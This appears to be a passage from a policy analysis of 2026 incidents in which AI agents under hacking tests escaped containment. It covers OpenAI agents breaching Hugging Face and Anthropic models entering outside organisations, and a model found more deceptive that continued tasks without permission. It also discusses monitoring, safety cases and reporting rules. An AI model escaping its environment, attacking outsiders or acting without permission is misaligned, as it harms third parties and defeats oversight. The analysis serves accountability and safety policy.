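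The decision on 27 June is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it and similar lapses as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had a plan for responding to safety incidents, but it started to define which model behaviours staff must escalate only afterwards. This suggests the on-call staff had no clear rule to break. OpenAI was still reviewing its response when it published its report in August.

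That decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, and staff may have correctly dismissed many similar alerts. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many they dismissed and what each team had been told. The people who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage apparently didn't understand its significance.

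The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then, OpenAI had found evidence that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the internal service, and had linked earlier activity there to agents in the same test. OpenAI could have suspected from this that the agents would look for another way out, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. The claim is good evidence that the monitors can recognise this kind of incident, but weaker evidence that they would have caught it in July or will catch a different kind.

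### The organisations that were harmed

None of the victims took part in assessing the tests. Hugging Face didn't agree to the risk that OpenAI's agents would escape, and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered and the Australian government didn't agree to the risks they faced either. Singapore's frameworks wouldn't have changed this, because they let the deploying organisation judge the residual risk. IMDA's advice on telling people about an agent covers customers and employees, not strangers whose computers the agent might attack.

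An agent that reaches the internet could attack almost anyone, so a developer can't ask everyone at risk for consent. But when deciding whether to run a test, the developer can assume the agent might escape and take into account the harm to outsiders. An independent evaluator working inside the company could check that the developer has done this.

Victims also need to know what happened. Anthropic's tests affected three organisations, and the first two that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything. They could change their passwords and check what the models had taken only because Anthropic had searched its own records and told them. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but identifying it as OpenAI's agents required information from both companies.

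### What the developers changed

In August, OpenAI began to require monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping is now the default for these alerts, whereas in June the on-call team had to judge whether to stop.

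OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft.

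According to 卜's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposal has some strong features. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and the company publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, so the strength of the veto depends on their willingness to delay their employer's most important projects.

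In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that even full implementation would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also considers training frontier models without live internet access to be responsible, and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the new environments.

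Containment failed again in September, within weeks of the August measures. An agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The harm seems to have been much smaller this time. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that real-time monitoring had also enabled OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. On this limited evidence, OpenAI has improved more at detecting and reporting escapes than at preventing them.

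OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would continue tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's published thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, whereas these faults are closer to the unauthorised actions on IMDA's list. The decision suggests that OpenAI was considering the kind of risk a deployer would assess, even though its framework didn't yet spell that risk out.

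Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It promised to monitor its test records continuously and to check its suppliers more rigorously. In August it temporarily halted some training, tightened security and reorganised some of its work, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Anthropic later delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, but said this was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek).

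The companies have also begun to discuss common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability limits around the start of December. Under the proposal, each developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes a limit. OpenAI's leaders did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

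### What governments changed

Governments have mostly responded with new documents and inquiries rather than revised frameworks. The October list of practices from NIST, NSA and CISA matches these incidents most closely. Its advice to confirm containment before agents resume work addresses the decision OpenAI faced on 7 July.

Singapore's review of its frameworks had not produced a new version of the Model Framework by early December. A revision could advise deployers to ask suppliers whether their models have escaped from tests. Rules for the tests themselves would fit better in a document for developers.

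Australia has set up a task force on the breaches and is considering further regulation. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Requiring developers to tell both the victim and the regulator within three days of discovery would be demanding but realistic. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had entered three days after identifying the incidents. Under that rule, the Australian government would have heard about the Medicare breach by early September at the latest, and possibly a month sooner.
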